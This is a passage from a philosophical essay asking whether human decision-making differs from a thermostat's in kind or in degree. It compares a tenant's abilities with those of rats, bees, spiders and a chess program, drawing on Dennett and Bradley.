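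### A difference of kind or of degree

The best argument that people differ from simple systems only in degree is that each of the tenant's abilities has a simpler relative.

| The tenant | An ordinary thermostat | Something in between |
|---|---|---|
| Considers a visit that may not happen | Responds to the present reading | A controller that forecasts the temperature |
| Heats the room because of what that would achieve | Switches on because the strip has bent | A rat that presses a lever for the food it brings |
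| Asks how sure to be of the choice | Has no measure of confidence | A bee that declines a difficult choice |
| Questions how much warmth matters | Has a dial for someone else to turn | A rat that finds it no longer likes a food |
| Looks for another option, then stops | Has a fixed menu | A chess program that works out its legal moves |
| Keeps to a plan unless the friend calls | Stays on until the room reaches 21 | A spider that follows its chosen route when it can't see the prey |

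Dennett imagined an engineer adding such abilities to a thermostat one at a time. It would be hard to say which addition turned it into something that really decides. People don't always use the abilities in the first column. They act out of habit, and they sometimes invent their reasons afterwards.

Bradley says that the thermostat lacks "a number of the essential characteristics of human decision making". It seems to lack one of them entirely, the ability to judge what its actions would bring about, and would still lack it however good its sensor became. But this ability distinguishes rats as well as people from thermostats, since the rats that stopped pressing the lever for unwanted food were using some knowledge of what the lever did.

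We would need a different line to separate people from rats, and the most promising candidate is that people can apply one of these abilities to another. The tenant can ask whether they are sure enough to stop looking for options, whether a plan is still worth keeping, and whether the comfort they are planning for is worth wanting. The experiments on rats, bees and spiders give no sign of anything like this. A rat can lose its taste for sugar water, but it doesn't seem to consider whether it should want the sugar water.

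Even this ability may come in degrees, since people vary in how well they judge their own confidence and rarely question most of their values. The tenant therefore differs in kind from a thermostat, and the change comes where a system starts to act on what it expects its actions to do. The evidence shows a very large difference between the rat and the tenant, but it doesn't establish whether there is another such change between them, or where it would be.
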